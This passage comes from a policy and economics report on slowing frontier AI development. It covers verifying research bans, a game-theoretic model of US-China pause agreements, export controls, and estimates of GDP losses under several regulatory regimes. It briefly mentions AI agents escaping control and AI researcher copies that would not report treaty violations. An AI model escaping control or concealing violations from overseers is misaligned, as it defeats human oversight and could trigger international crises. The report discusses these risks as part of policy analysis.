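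Research is much harder to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make it easier to detect.

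Scher lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research, including paying whistleblowers, interviewing researchers, placing auditors in AI companies and having AI review the companies' code. Inspectors could also test permitted models for improvements that their training doesn't explain. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, mostly because people tend to obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. That guess is plausible while research depends on a few thousand experts, but less convincing once AI can do the work, because a government could make thousands of copies of an AI researcher and none of them would report the violation.

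### The agreement clock

Even if monitoring works well at first, an agreement becomes harder to maintain as compute grows. Gan calls this the agreement clock. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A country that secretly resumes development after two years has far more compute than it had at the start, so it reaches the other's frontier sooner. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. The leader then has less time to discover the violation and respond, even though the visible gap between their models hasn't changed.

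To work out when cooperation fails, Gan gives each outcome a value.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values are based on survival being worth 1 to a country and sole control of advanced AI being worth another 4. The two countries split the value of control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and describes the other inputs as illustrative too.

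If the other country discovers a secret advance in time, it resumes development, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. When the catch-up time is 12 months, monitoring has to detect cheating at a rate of about 3.2% a month, and when it is 5.7 months, the rate has to be 6.7%. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, which at Gan's assumed price for monitoring covers a rate of at most 5.6%. The required rate exceeds that limit when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

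If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating later wouldn't catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If restarting development takes one month, the original date moves forward to month 14.8. If the two countries had equal compute, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

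The exact months mean little, because the payoffs are invented. When Gan replaces the assumed chances of catastrophe with those from the takeoff model, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the follower. In the model, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating by making it unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time.

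The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it's a problem for Plan A, whose pause lasts 60 months. Negotiators could require both countries to do the same safety research, which extends cooperation to month 25.5 in the example. They could also stop compute from growing, which would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. Scher's treaty allows the Executive Council to limit annual chip production for this reason. Plan A lets compute keep growing, and the AI Futures Project recognises that the accumulated chips could cause a very fast takeoff if the deal collapsed. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would make both countries poorer if either one left the deal.

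### Export controls and diplomacy

Without an agreement, the United States can try to increase the time China would need to catch up. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying, which roughly represents better protection against theft and distillation, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents restrictions on chips, adds 1.3 months. Gan doesn't compare the costs of these measures, but the result suggests that export controls without better security would leave China free to keep copying, its main source of progress.

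Those controls had a large loophole, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimated the same month that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. This compares only two sites, but Epoch AI also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. A large lead in computing power gives the United States more room to slow down, but it may also make China less willing to accept a pause that keeps it behind.

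Diplomacy hasn't produced any limits on development. The closest the United States and China have come is the hotline for AI incidents associated with the Trump–Xi visit of September 2026. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't show either side what the other is training. IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. That work could begin before either government was ready to accept restrictions.

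Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks could give inspectors useful experience, but none of these measures limits compute or the speed of development, so a country could probably sign the compact without slowing down.

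## Estimating the loss of output and investment in the first years

The cost of a slowdown is how much less the economy would produce with the law than without it. In the first three years, most of this loss would come from companies building fewer data centres, shareholders spending less because their shares have fallen, and customers waiting longer for better products. Audits and weaker competition would add smaller amounts.

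Estimates of a law's cost have to start from a realistic forecast of growth without it. The AI boom could fade anyway, so assuming an endless boom would exaggerate the cost. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, and its forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

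### What AI adds to output now

Estimates of AI investment vary with what they include. The investment firm Apollo expected the largest cloud companies to make about $646 billion of capital investments in 2026, or about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to Fortune (2026). Some of that money has little to do with AI. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025 (Soto, Thieu and Allen, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, 2026). A broader estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh puts US spending on data centres and related infrastructure at more than $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局*, 2026). That averages about 3.6% of GDP a year.

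If this spending stopped, US GDP would fall by much less than the amount spent, because companies import a lot of the equipment. Suppose a company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract $1 million of imports, because GDP covers only what a country produces. Cancelling the order therefore leaves US GDP unchanged, and the Taiwanese manufacturer bears the loss. Cancelling a $1 million contract with an American builder lowers US GDP by about $1 million.

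Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimate AI's net contribution to GDP growth by adding up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting the contribution of net imports of computers and parts. Each item's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. For example, computer investment worth 1% of GDP adds 0.4 percentage points to growth if it rises by 40% a year, but nothing if it stays constant.

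Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by this method, AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total, after 0.45 points were subtracted for imports. In the last quarter of 2025, it added 0.75 points before imports were subtracted and 0.14 after. The categories counted as AI investment include plenty of ordinary software and electrical equipment, so even the net figures could be too high.

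Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth in the third quarter of 2026 as investment in computers and software added. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American builders, so the boom probably still added something to growth on net.

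Imports also help explain why economists have published such different estimates. Goldman Sachs found that AI added almost nothing to growth in 2025, while the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year, according to Gizmodo. Furman's figure doesn't subtract imports. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, doesn't subtract them either in his broadest measure, by which technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. President Trump has used the investment boom as an argument against state regulation of AI. Anyone who makes that argument with figures that don't subtract imports overstates what the United States would lose at first, though other countries would lose a great deal. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher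 than a year earlier. The IMF's managing director warned that a slowdown in the AI industry "would be felt across the world", according to The Express Tribune's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

### Building AI and using it

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Growth was slower in the earlier quarters, and the chart accompanying Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows a rate of 0.2% at the end of 2025. Over the whole year, GDP grew by about 2.2%.

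The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the same year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Output per hour isn't accelerating, as it should be if the use of AI were already transforming the economy. Building AI has a more visible effect. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the third quarter, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Inventories, which are goods that companies have produced but not sold, also contributed to the jump in GDP. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that they accounted for the biggest change from the previous quarter.

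The productivity figures support the argument that a slowdown would cost little for now, because companies are still learning to use the models they have. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI by August 2025. But surveys cited by Soto and colleagues suggest that firms use it lightly, and productivity has not clearly grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others.

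Programmers are a good test, since they are among the heaviest users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The extra code was apparently no worse, but the count may overstate the gain in output, because developers told to double their output can split one change into two.

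Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The gap between coding and releases may exist because companies need more reviewers, better testing and new routines, all of which they could add while using today's models. A slowdown would then do them little harm for a few years. Or the remaining work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to release, may be too hard for today's models, in which case a slowdown would prolong the bottleneck. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that have used the same model for a year are still becoming more productive with it.

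The lack of extra downloads suggests a third limit, that people may not want much more software. The argument that a slowdown would cost little seems fairly good for the first year or two but weaker after that, as companies finish reorganising. It only covers the use of AI, though, and investment can fall long before anyone feels the lack of a new model.

### Less investment in data centres

The direct loss of GDP from lower AI investment is

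AI investment as a share of GDP × the percentage fall in that investment × the share of the spending that stays in the United States

We assume that AI investment is 3% of GDP, which lies between Apollo's estimate and Van Nieuwerburgh's. The Federal Reserve economists' figures imply that 62% of AI investment's contribution to growth remained after subtracting imports in the first quarter of 2026, but only 19% in the quarter before. If 40% remains, roughly the midpoint, halving AI investment would lower GDP by 0.6%. The loss would be 0.3% if 20% remains and 0.9% if 60% remains.

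The total could be larger, because builders who lose their jobs also spend less. It could also be smaller, because AI competes with the rest of the economy for workers, equipment and loans. Rainey reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres squeezed out home building. Baker (2026) adds in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in some regions can't find construction workers, and that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. If AI companies bought less, other industries would benefit, but they might need a year or more to plan new projects and hire the workers.

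A slowdown would probably shrink the trade deficit too. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, compare the AI boom to earlier periods when equipment improved so quickly that companies had to keep buying the newest generation to benefit. Those periods tended to worsen the US current account balance for a long time.

### Lower share prices

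People who expect a slowdown to be expensive from the start point out that investors pay for future models. A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so it can fall as soon as a law looks likely to pass, even if customers are happy with current models. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that lower expectations of AI profits could reduce investment and cause an abrupt fall in markets, even if AI made the economy more productive.

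The size of the fall depends on whether the law delays profits or eliminates them. Suppose all of a company's value comes from future models, and investors value a profit one year away at 10% less than the same profit today. If the example rule delayed every profit by ten months, the company would lose about 8% of its value. Ten months is the delay that Gan's equation gives for the end of takeoff. A four-year delay would cost the company about a third of its value, and a permanent ban would cost it everything. Most companies would lose less, because they also earn money from existing models and other products.

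Falling share prices then make households feel poorer, so they spend less. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth did not grow in 2026, after inflation, growth in consumer spending would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. For wealth to stay flat, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have to fall by about 7% in the second half of the year.

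In January, the IMF (2026) cited a scenario in which a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit reduced global growth by 0.4%. A more severe scenario from October reduces global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. In that scenario, AI disappoints or earns much less than investors expected, US investment and Asian exports fall, and stock markets plunge. The IMF stresses that the severe scenario is not a forecast.

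Neither scenario involves a law that slows AI. The example rule would leave companies with working products and paying customers, so it should do less damage than the discovery that AI doesn't make money. The October scenario more closely resembles a ban, which would eliminate much of the profit investors expect. The IMF also thinks that AI programs escaping control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could destroy confidence in the industry. So although a law could cause a crash, it could also prevent one by preventing such an incident.

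The investors' argument is therefore strong for share prices, but investment would probably fall more gradually. Companies have multi-year contracts for much of their compute, and builders usually finish a data centre that is nearly complete. New projects are easier to stop. In October, two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public because markets were volatile, 凤凰网 reports.

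### Compliance and competition

Audits are cheap compared with the other costs. If five frontier companies each needed 200 inspectors and compliance engineers, at $1 million a year per person, the total would be $1 billion, or about 0.003% of GDP. The example rule's minimum for safety research would cost the companies far more, because it could divert another fifth of their compute. This diversion would barely change GDP, because national accounts treat spending on both safety and capability research as investment.

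Audits are a bigger burden for smaller companies. A $50 million audit costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million, the level at which the main duties of California's SB 53 begin. If the smaller companies left the market, the others could charge more.

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, and weaker competition raises prices by 10% and reduces use by 10%. Customers would pay $18 billion more for the AI they still bought, but the companies would receive that money, so it isn't lost output. The loss comes from the use that customers gave up, which was worth about $1 billion more to them than they would have paid for it at the old price. The largest companies' share prices might even rise while everyone else was worse off, so share prices are an unreliable guide to what a law costs the public.

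### Comparing three regimes

The next table applies these methods to the example rule, a freeze on each company's total compute, and a superintelligence ban with a general pause on training. The percentage falls in investment and household wealth are assumptions, which readers can replace with better ones. The loss from delayed products is based on the IMF's January estimate that AI could raise US output by 0.3% within a year if it began to produce the promised benefits. Of this, 0.2 percentage points are assumed to come from newer models and 0.1 from wider use of existing ones.

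| First-year loss, % of US GDP | Example rule | Freeze on total compute | Ban and general pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Spending by shareholders | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Delayed products | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Compliance and weaker competition | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Total | About 0.6 | About 1.7 | About 2.1 |

Under the example rule, companies can keep selling all their existing models and developing new ones, so the table uses a fall in investment of only 15%. A company that wants one more chip for AI R&D has to buy 20 chips and find customers for 14 of them. This would discourage a company with few customers, but one with a long waiting list might build faster than before. Shareholders' spending falls by half as much as in Econbrowser's example. Research initially runs at 45% of its normal pace, which removes a little over half of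 the gain from newer models.

The rule might also make existing models cheaper. A company that raises the share of its compute that serves customers from 45% to 70% has 56% more to sell. If it sold all of this capacity, its revenue would rise by 9% if that took a 30% price cut, but fall by 22% if it had to halve its prices. Customers would gain either way, and the table omits this gain.

A freeze on total compute reduces investment the most, because companies are only allowed to replace old chips and have little reason to start new buildings. The table shows an assumed fall of 70%. Chip makers would lose most of their revenue from frontier companies, and the assumed loss of shareholder spending equals Econbrowser's figure. AI services would become more expensive as more people competed for a fixed supply of compute. The losses in the table therefore include the whole gain from wider use and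 about a third of the gain from newer models.

Under a ban and general pause, companies would no longer need chips for training and experiments, which take half of a frontier company's compute in Gan's scenario. Investment would therefore fall by half. Data centres would lose less investment than under a freeze, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. Share prices would fall much further, because the ban would remove profits that the other two regimes mostly delay. The table therefore doubles Econbrowser's figure for lost spending. Businesses would keep the AI tools they already use, unless the law's definition of superintelligence also covered models on sale today, in which case the cost would be much higher.

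The first-year loss would be about $200 billion under the example rule and nearly $700 billion under the ban. The IMF forecasts 2.3% growth in 2027, which the example rule would reduce to about 1.7% and the ban to nearly zero. If investment and spending stayed at their lower levels and the losses from delayed products grew steadily, the three-year loss would total about 2% of one year's GDP under the example rule, between 5% and 6% under the freeze, and 7% under the ban. These totals are pessimistic because they assume that builders find no other work and that the Federal Reserve doesn't cut interest rates to support the economy.

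The biggest uncertainty for the example rule is how share prices would react. If investors saw the rule as the first step towards a ban, shareholders might cut their spending as much as under the ban, and the first-year loss would rise from 0.6% to 1.6% of GDP. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying in the law when the limits expire and what companies must show before the government relaxes them.

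## Estimating the loss of growth over decades

Most of the first-year loss comes from cancelled building projects and cautious shareholders, and an economy can recover from both. Over decades, the cost depends mainly on how much AI would have added to growth, and for how long. A ten-month delay costs very little if AI makes the country 4% richer once, but trillions of dollars if AI makes the economy grow ten percentage points faster every year.

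### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output. Suppose AI would make the US economy 4% larger over ten years and then add nothing more. A law that delayed this by about ten months (0.85 years) would leave output about 0.3% lower while the gain was building up, and the economy would reach the full 4% gain ten months late. The total loss would be 4% of output for 0.85 years, or 3.4% of one year's GDP.

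A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. If AI adds Δg to annual growth and a law postpones the start by d years, the economy misses d years of extra growth and never makes them up. In every later year, output is lower by the share

1 − e^(−Δg·d)

The formula follows from comparing output with and without the law. After t years, the extra growth would have multiplied output by e^(Δg·t) without the law, but only by e^(Δg·(t−d)) with it. Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−Δg·d), which does not depend on t, so the percentage gap never closes.

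The table applies the formula to two of the delays from Gan's equation.

| Output lost in every later year | AI adds 1 point to growth | AI adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Example rule (0.85 years) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Example rule and frozen compute (4.4 years) | 4% | 36% |

Even a loss of 0.8% of GDP is more than $250 billion a year at the economy's present size. Over 30 years, it adds up to about a quarter of one year's GDP, roughly seven times the loss from delaying the 4% level effect.

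The same loss sounds smaller when expressed as a delay. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and 12% with it. An economy that is 8% behind but growing at 12% reaches any given standard of living eight and a half months late. For the 36% loss, the delay is a little under four years. Both measures are correct, but opponents of a law will probably quote the percentages and supporters the delay.

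A lasting ban has no fixed d, so the gap in output widens every year. After 30 years, output would be 26% lower if the ban reduced annual growth by one percentage point, and 95% lower if it reduced growth by ten points.

The formula probably overstates the loss from a temporary delay, for two reasons. Companies take years to adopt new tools, so a ten-month delay in the models may delay output by less than ten months. The formula also assumes that the extra growth never ends. If AI added ten percentage points to annual growth for 20 years and then stopped, the delayed economy would have the same 20 years of fast growth ten months later, and would then catch up with the economy that had no delay.

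Many economists expect something like this. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a one-time increase in research permanently raises the stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. In such a model, the formula is a reasonable estimate of the gap during the decades when AI is transforming the economy, but is much too high after that.

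### Why bottlenecks may keep growth low

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that AI's effect on growth may be limited by what it can't do. *A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) explains that producing almost anything requires many tasks, and doing one of them badly can ruin the result. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the other tasks hold back output and absorb most of the spending. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, but hasn't made them 100 million times more productive. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only 2% or 3% richer if no other task sped up.

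The strength of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, extra output from one task is useless without more of all the others. In a simple economy where people do all the work, suppose machines take over a share s of the tasks at no cost and people move to the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

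(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti use a σ of 0.2, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5.

| Share of tasks that machines do for free | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.2) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 4 |
| 90% | 18 | 100 |
| 99% | 316 | 10,000 |

As with the automation of AI R&D, the last few tasks matter most. The effect on annual growth also depends on how fast tasks are automated. With a σ of 0.2, automating half of all tasks over 35 years adds about 2.5 percentage points to annual growth, while automating them in five years adds 17. These figures are upper limits, because real machines cost money. Δg includes only the effect of automation faster than the usual pace, because automation has been going on for more than a century.

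Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Economies therefore grow partly by moving tasks from people to machines, which accounts for around half of past growth according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But historically, only about 2% of the remaining tasks have been automated each year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that Jones and Tonetti expect output to be only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion to become detectable perhaps after 2100. The 4% gain is equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year.

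*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), by the investor Peter McCluskey, objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show how general-purpose AI affects the pace of automation. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour around 2030. He expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, whereas growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13%.

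McCluskey is right that old data can't rule out a sudden change of pace, and in the formula above the pace matters more than the choice between the two values of σ. But his main evidence is that AI completes increasingly long tasks in METR's tests, which mostly involve software. He claims that the pattern extends to physical work. Jones doubts this and lists rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class among the tasks that humans will keep doing for decades.

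### Why AI might multiply growth

The case for very fast growth from AI starts from the fact that a country can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If it doubles its machines with the same workforce, output rises by much less than double, so each further round of investment adds less. AI that could fully replace workers would remove this limit. The economist Golub, reviewing a model by Epoch AI, highlights that it captures this change in the role of labour.

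Suppose $1 of chips and robots produced $1 of output a year. A country that reinvested 30% of its output and lost 10% of its equipment to wear each year would grow by 20% a year. Growth could be faster if some of the AI workers did research that made chips and robots cheaper.

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, which links spending on compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output and further investment. In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That now looks badly wrong, because the US economy is still growing at an ordinary pace.

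The model's results for a given level of automation may be more reliable than its dates for reaching that level. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds uncertainty among investors and obstacles to workers changing jobs, and still finds world growth of 12% once AI has automated 40% of tasks. At the historical automation pace of 2% a year, reaching 40% would take about 25 years. People who accept the model's economics can therefore disagree by decades about when a delay becomes expensive.

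### Recent forecasts

The lowest well-known estimate, now outdated, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks that the models of that time could help with were of low value or beyond their reliable abilities. Some later forecasts are also low. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projected in 2025 that AI would raise the level of GDP, not its annual growth rate, by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The OECD estimated in the same year that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade in the countries most exposed to it.

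*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, while official and private forecasts for the long run are typically 1.7%. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists gave a median forecast of only 3.5% growth in 2050. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

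The survey appeared in March, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to about the summer. That is a reason to think rapid progress is more likely than the respondents thought, but it gives little reason to change the 3.5% figure, which already assumes rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that most of the long-run disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The economists were also uncertain about their own forecasts. Combining their individual ranges gives a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2050 would exceed 8.4% if AI progressed rapidly.

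Korinek and colleagues, writing for a research institute at Anthropic, offer three scenarios for 2030 without estimating how likely each is. The economy grows by 2.0% a year without AI, and by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% with it. In the 15.4% scenario, AI affects 30% of all tasks and more than doubles productivity on them. Growth would fall from this rate once businesses had finished adopting AI. However, the model leaves out robots and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, so its scenarios could be too low.

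The table shows the results of applying the delay formula to these forecasts, treating the extra growth as permanent. The growth that AI adds is the forecast minus 2%, except that 1.7% is subtracted for the survey and an assumed 3% for Epoch AI's world forecast.

| Forecast | Points AI adds to growth | Loss from the example rule | Loss with frozen compute too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, average to 2040 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 1% |
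| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | 0.4 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists' median | 0.8 | 0.7% | 3% |
| The same economists, assuming rapid AI progress | 1.8 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change | 3.4 | 3% | 14% |
| Epoch AI, 40% of tasks automated | 9 | 7% | 33% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | 13.4 | 11% | 45% |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2040 | 28 | 21% | 71% |

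The cost of the example rule varies by a factor of about 80 across these forecasts. The two laws never differ by more than about fivefold, so the estimate depends more on AI's predicted effect on growth than on the predicted length of the delay.

Forecasts also depend on how people are asked. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the median answers as inputs, their model projected GDP about 8% higher by 2030, close to their "substantial" scenario. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.5%. Either the public underestimates the growth its own beliefs about AI imply, or the model overestimates it.

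In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Almost all of the output lost to a delay would therefore have gone to owners of capital rather than workers, unless the government redistributed it. A delay would also postpone the unemployment.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

Barnett, who thinks faster AI development would benefit people alive today, compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but much of the progress that followed depended on it. He argues that AI able to replace workers would eventually drive nearly all innovation, so stopping AI would be like stopping technology as a whole.

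Historical growth rates complicate the comparison. As Jones points out, average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and growth did not accelerate when electricity arrived. Electricity may still have been important, because ideas have become harder to find and growth might have slowed without great inventions. AI could likewise add a percentage point to growth that would otherwise have fallen to 1%, leaving the official growth rate at its usual 2%.

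Suppose electricity added half a percentage point to annual American growth for 50 years, starting in 1880. A ten-month pause in 1880 would have made Americans about 0.4% poorer until around 1930, after which they would have caught up. A ban lasting until 1910 would have made them 14% poorer by then. Barnett's comparison is therefore a good argument against a lasting ban but not against a short delay.

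The loss also depends on what technology people can still use during a pause. Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882, so a pause in 1880 would have left people with very little electricity. A pause on AI development, by contrast, would leave businesses with models they have barely learned to use. McCluskey made this objection to Barnett, claiming that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, because engineers would keep adapting existing AI to robots and other uses.

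The model used by Korinek and colleagues offers a rough test, although it excludes robots. In that model, growth reaches 5.4% in 2030 if businesses use AI for 12% of the economy's tasks and become 57% more productive at them. In mid-2026, AI could help with about 14% of tasks, and businesses used it in roughly a tenth of those cases. If models frozen in 2027 could help with 20% of tasks, reaching 12% by 2030 would require businesses to use them in 60% of those cases, the adoption rate in the extreme scenario.

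Growth above 5% is thus possible without better models, but "comfortably" is too confident, since slower adoption would spread the same gain over more years. Robots could make up the difference, and McCluskey expects them to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even after a pause. Barnett firmly disagrees, and adds that limits on chip supply would slow robots too, because training them in simulation takes a lot of compute. This objection is sound for a freeze on total compute but weaker for the example rule, since robot makers count as customers.

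McCluskey's broader point holds even if his figure is too high. The estimated loss from a law that slows new models should include only the growth that those models would have added. If annual growth would be 12% with steadily improving models and 5% if models stopped improving, a full halt would lower annual growth by seven percentage points rather than ten. A ten-month halt would then lower later output by about 6% instead of 8%.

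### Delayed medical progress

Estimates of lost output leave out one of the largest possible harms of delay, which is preventable death and illness. Barnett argues that many of his relatives could be spared death or serious illness if AI speeds up medicine, but would probably die first if advanced AI arrived many years late. Even a pure level effect in medicine would cause a permanent loss, because an economy's later recovery doesn't bring back the people who died during the delay.

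About 3 million people die in the United States each year. If AI-assisted medicine would eventually cut that by 5%, a ten-month delay would mean that about 130,000 people die earlier than they otherwise would. Jones also considers AI that halves mortality, which would raise the number to about 1.3 million. He values a life at $10 million, so 130,000 deaths would be a loss of $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of one year's GDP. Many of those people would be old, so counting years of life lost would give a lower figure.

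These numbers are based on the assumption that a ten-month delay in AI delays treatments by ten months. Whether it does depends on what limits medical progress. If every drug needs five years of trials, a drug discovered ten months late reaches patients ten months late. But if hospitals can run only a limited number of trials and have a long queue of promising drugs, a later discovery may not delay treatment at all. Researchers could also keep using existing models under the example rule, probably at lower prices. The medical harm would be greatest under a long ban, or under a freeze that left laboratories competing with every other customer for compute.

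## Checking the estimates against earlier regulated technologies

The delays and costs calculated so far come from models, because no government has yet slowed AI by law. But governments have slowed other technologies, and economists have measured some of the effects. In the four cases below, they used fairly ordinary tools, such as licences, safety tests and limits on the use of data.

| Case | What officials restricted | How long | What happened elsewhere |
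|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Building reactors | Since the early 1970s | China, Russia and South Korea kept building |
| US drug approval | Selling drugs without proof that they work | Since 1962 | Some new drugs reached European patients first |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Growing and importing them | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004, very little farming since | Farmers in the Americas adopted them |
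| EU data protection | Collecting and using personal data | Since May 2018 | American investors made fewer European deals |

### Nuclear power in the United States

New nuclear reactors became too expensive to build, although no federal law banned them. Plants started in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and those started ten years later cost about nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Federal regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. Nuclear output still more than doubled between the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and 1990, according to the American Enterprise Institute, as utilities finished plants they had already begun.

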